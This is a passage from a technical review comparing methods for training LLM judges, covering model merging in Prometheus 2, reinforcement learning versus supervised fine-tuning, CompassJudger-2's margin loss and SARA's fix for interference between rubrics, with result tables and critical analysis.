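Here θ_d stands for the weights of the scoring judge, θ_p for those of the pairwise judge, and α for the share given to the scoring judge. If a particular weight is 0.2 in one judge and 0.4 in the other, and α is 0.5, the merged judge has 0.3. The merged judge is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. The released judges use a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly drops some of the changes made by fine-tuning and enlarges the rest before averaging.

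The next table compares the methods on two base models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. The pointwise columns give the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK. The pairwise columns give the average percentage agreement with human choices on three other tests.

| Training | Mistral, pointwise | Mistral, pairwise | Mixtral, pointwise | Mixtral, pairwise |
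|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1 | 0.541 | 74.6 |
| Pointwise only | 0.539 | 64.8 | 0.625 | 64.4 |
| Pairwise only | – | 72.6 | – | 75.4 |
| Both, trained together | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Both, merged | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

For both base models, joint training lowered the pointwise correlation compared with pointwise training alone, while merging raised it. (Kim and colleagues give two different FLASK figures for the merged Mistral judge. The lower would reduce its average to 0.610, still the highest in its column.) Merging outperformed joint training less consistently on human choices, by 3.9 points for Mixtral but only 0.4 for Mistral.

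Kim and colleagues tested whether merging helps only because averaging two models cancels out random errors. They merged two pointwise judges trained with different random seeds, and did the same with two pairwise judges. Neither merged judge beat a single judge of its kind on average, so the benefit seems to come from combining the pointwise and pairwise formats. The researchers can't fully explain why merging works better than joint training.

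The benefit also appears in agreement with human graders. On FLASK, the correlation rose from 0.377 to 0.545 for Mistral and from 0.420 to 0.555 for Mixtral. These gains are on another group's rubrics and labels, though the judges' training probably covered the broad qualities FLASK measures.

Merging gives a judge a second format but does not make it flexible in general. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Prometheus 2 supports only five-point scores and choices between two responses. They say that a user might want a ten-point scale, a ranking of five responses or a checklist, and that a model trained on one or two formats loses the flexibility to provide others.

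In R3's ablation, the judge trained only on pairs was still 91.5% accurate at true-or-false verdicts on BBH, almost the same as its base model and slightly better than the judge trained only on true-or-false examples. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't always limit a judge to the format it was trained on. Imitating written reasoning and leaving the original weights fixed may both have helped.

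### Reinforcement learning or imitation

Reinforcement learning trains a judge on its own attempts instead of text from other sources, so the judge might improve while keeping more of the base model's abilities.

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) provides the sharpest contrast between the methods. The team, at Meta, trained image judges from Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that reads both text and pictures. In every training task, the judge gave a verdict on a single image, such as whether it was safe or matched a description. One judge learned from the labels by supervised fine-tuning. The other, MT-RL-Judge, was trained by reinforcement learning. It made 20 attempts at each item and, like RewardAnything, was rewarded for accuracy and for using the required format.

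Wu and colleagues then tested both judges on MJ-Bench, in which a judge chooses the better of two images. The scores are macro-F1 percentages, where macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

| Judge | Six training tasks (average) | MJ-Bench, match with text | MJ-Bench, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned base model | 67.3 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.9 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
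| Reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 60.6 | 82.2 |

The supervised judge and MT-RL-Judge, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did equally well on the training tasks. When judging safety in the new format, the supervised judge scored 23.7 points below its base model, while MT-RL-Judge scored 9.2 points above it. On matching images with text, MT-RL-Judge beat the base model by only 1.2 points.

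Both judges were trained on safety and matching with text, so this tests a new format much more than new criteria. It also involves images, and a judge trained on only one image at a time may have particular trouble with two.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, either. The supervised judge's training prompts required a one-word answer without explanation, while MT-RL-Judge's required it to reason first. R3's supervised judge also scored far below its base model when trained without reasoning to imitate, but above it when trained with reasoning. Some or even most of the collapse of Wu and colleagues' supervised judge may therefore come from the one-word answers. They could have checked this by training a third judge to imitate written reasoning.

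Other comparisons are mixed. Yu and colleagues, who developed RewardAnything, found that reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by nearly 20 points on unseen principles. But Singh and colleagues' supervised and preference-trained judges all still outperformed their base models on new mathematics questions. The clearest failures come from judges trained by imitation, though imitation doesn't always damage a judge.

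*CompassJudger-2* describes a method in between. Its developers had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, write several judgments of an item and kept those with the correct verdict. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on this text, with an extra penalty on the verdict itself:

L = max(0, γ − log p(correct) + log p(wrong))

Here p(correct) and p(wrong) are the probabilities the judge gives to the correct verdict and to a wrong one. The developers set γ to 10, so the penalty disappears only when the correct verdict is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as probable as the wrong one. The developers call this a policy gradient loss, a term from reinforcement learning, but the judge still learns from text that another model wrote in advance.

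The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 72.1% on four benchmarks with the penalty and 69.9% without it, compared with 57.3% for its base model. About 85% of the improvement therefore came from the data and ordinary supervised training. Almost two-thirds of the penalty's gain came from one benchmark, and none of the four tests whether the judge can apply unseen criteria.

The developers also tested how CompassJudger-2 reacts to a changed prompt, adding a sentence that said users prefer more detailed responses when both responses are correct and do what the user asked. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, this lowered the accuracy of RISE-32B, a competing judge, by 10.67 points, while CompassJudger-2 changed less. The developers interpret this stability as better generalisation. But the added sentence is also a new criterion, and a judge that follows it should change its verdict on some pairs.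 If the labels stayed the same, the test partly rewards a judge for ignoring the prompt.

### Applying several criteria at once

Users often have a checklist of criteria, and giving the judge the whole list in one prompt takes less compute than running it once per criterion. However, *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study from Peking University and Tencent, reports that the verdict on one criterion can change when other criteria are in the prompt. On HealthBench, untuned Qwen3-32B gave identical verdicts on every criterion under the two methods for only 36% of conversations.

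That figure sounds worse than it is, because the model gave the same verdict on 88.7% of individual rubrics. If ten verdicts each had an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would stay the same only 30% of the time. Still, a judge that applies a criterion properly shouldn't change its verdict because of the other criteria.

The team's remedy, called SARA, uses the model's own verdicts on single rubrics as the standard, so it needs no labels. The model first evaluates a response against the whole list. A program then cuts the text into sections, one for each rubric. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads each section with only that rubric in its prompt, and training moves the first model's word probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher slowly follows the model it is teaching:

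φ ← 0.999 φ + 0.001 θ

Here φ denotes the teacher's weights and θ the weights of the model being trained. A second loss term keeps the verdict lines and layout close to what the teacher would write if given the full list.

The team also tested whether the effect carries over to other datasets by training Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA, which covers scientific questions, and evaluating it on HealthBench and FLASK without further training. The table shows the percentage of rubric verdicts that were the same with the full list as with that rubric alone.

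| Test | Untuned | Trained on ResearchQA | Trained on the test's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 87.4 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| FLASK | 72.2 | 82.0 | 80.3 |

This tests fine-tuning on data from a new source, and the training made verdicts more consistent on both datasets. On HealthBench the gain was small, and the share of conversations with a fully identical set of verdicts stayed at 34%. The test doesn't measure whether the verdicts were correct.

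After training the models on HealthBench, the team checked the quality of their verdicts by comparing them with GPT-4.1's on the same dataset. When the models saw the full list of rubrics, agreement rose from 79.5% to 80.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 72.6% to 75.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 77.3% to 73.1% for Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it saw the full list than when it saw one rubric at a time, so its single-rubric verdicts were a poor standard. Related criteria can sometimes help a judge understand what each one requires.

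SARA also offers a cleaner comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The team trained another Qwen3-14B to imitate its own single-rubric evaluations, joined into one text. On ResearchQA, this judge was slightly more consistent than the one trained with SARA (90.9% against 90.0%), but it changed more of the base model's single-rubric verdicts (10.8% against 7.5%). Imitating fixed text therefore moved the judge further from its base model, even though the base model had written that text. The difference is much smaller than the collapse on MJ-Bench.

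### Which remedies have a controlled comparison behind them

In the comparisons below, each pair of judges shares a base model.

| Change | Effect | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning (Yu and colleagues) | +19.6 points | Criteria, from the same source |
| Merging instead of joint training (Mistral, Mixtral) | +0.139 and +0.075 in correlation | Rubrics, questions and responses |
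| Reasoning to imitate, instead of verdicts alone (R3) | +12.3 points on RM-Bench | Questions and responses |
| Varied instead of random examples (R3) | +6.5 points on RM-Bench | Questions and responses |
| Criteria for each question instead of each task type (Praetor) | +2.3 points on pairwise tests | Mixed, including the developers' own test sets |

MT-RL-Judge's training added reasoning as well as reinforcement learning, so its results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. SARA has a controlled comparison with its base model, but its transfer test covers only consistency. R3 was trained on a mixture of rubrics from 45 sources, and FLAMe on 102 tasks. Both scored higher than their base models or other judges, but neither study trained a matching judge on fewer kinds of criteria.

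Huang and colleagues' judges were therefore narrow partly because of how they were trained. With the same base model, R3's training raised or lowered performance depending on which examples the judge saw and whether it learned to reason. However, only two of the comparisons in the table clearly involve new rubrics. In the merging experiment, the labels for those rubrics came from GPT-4, and in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the same team wrote both the training and test principles.
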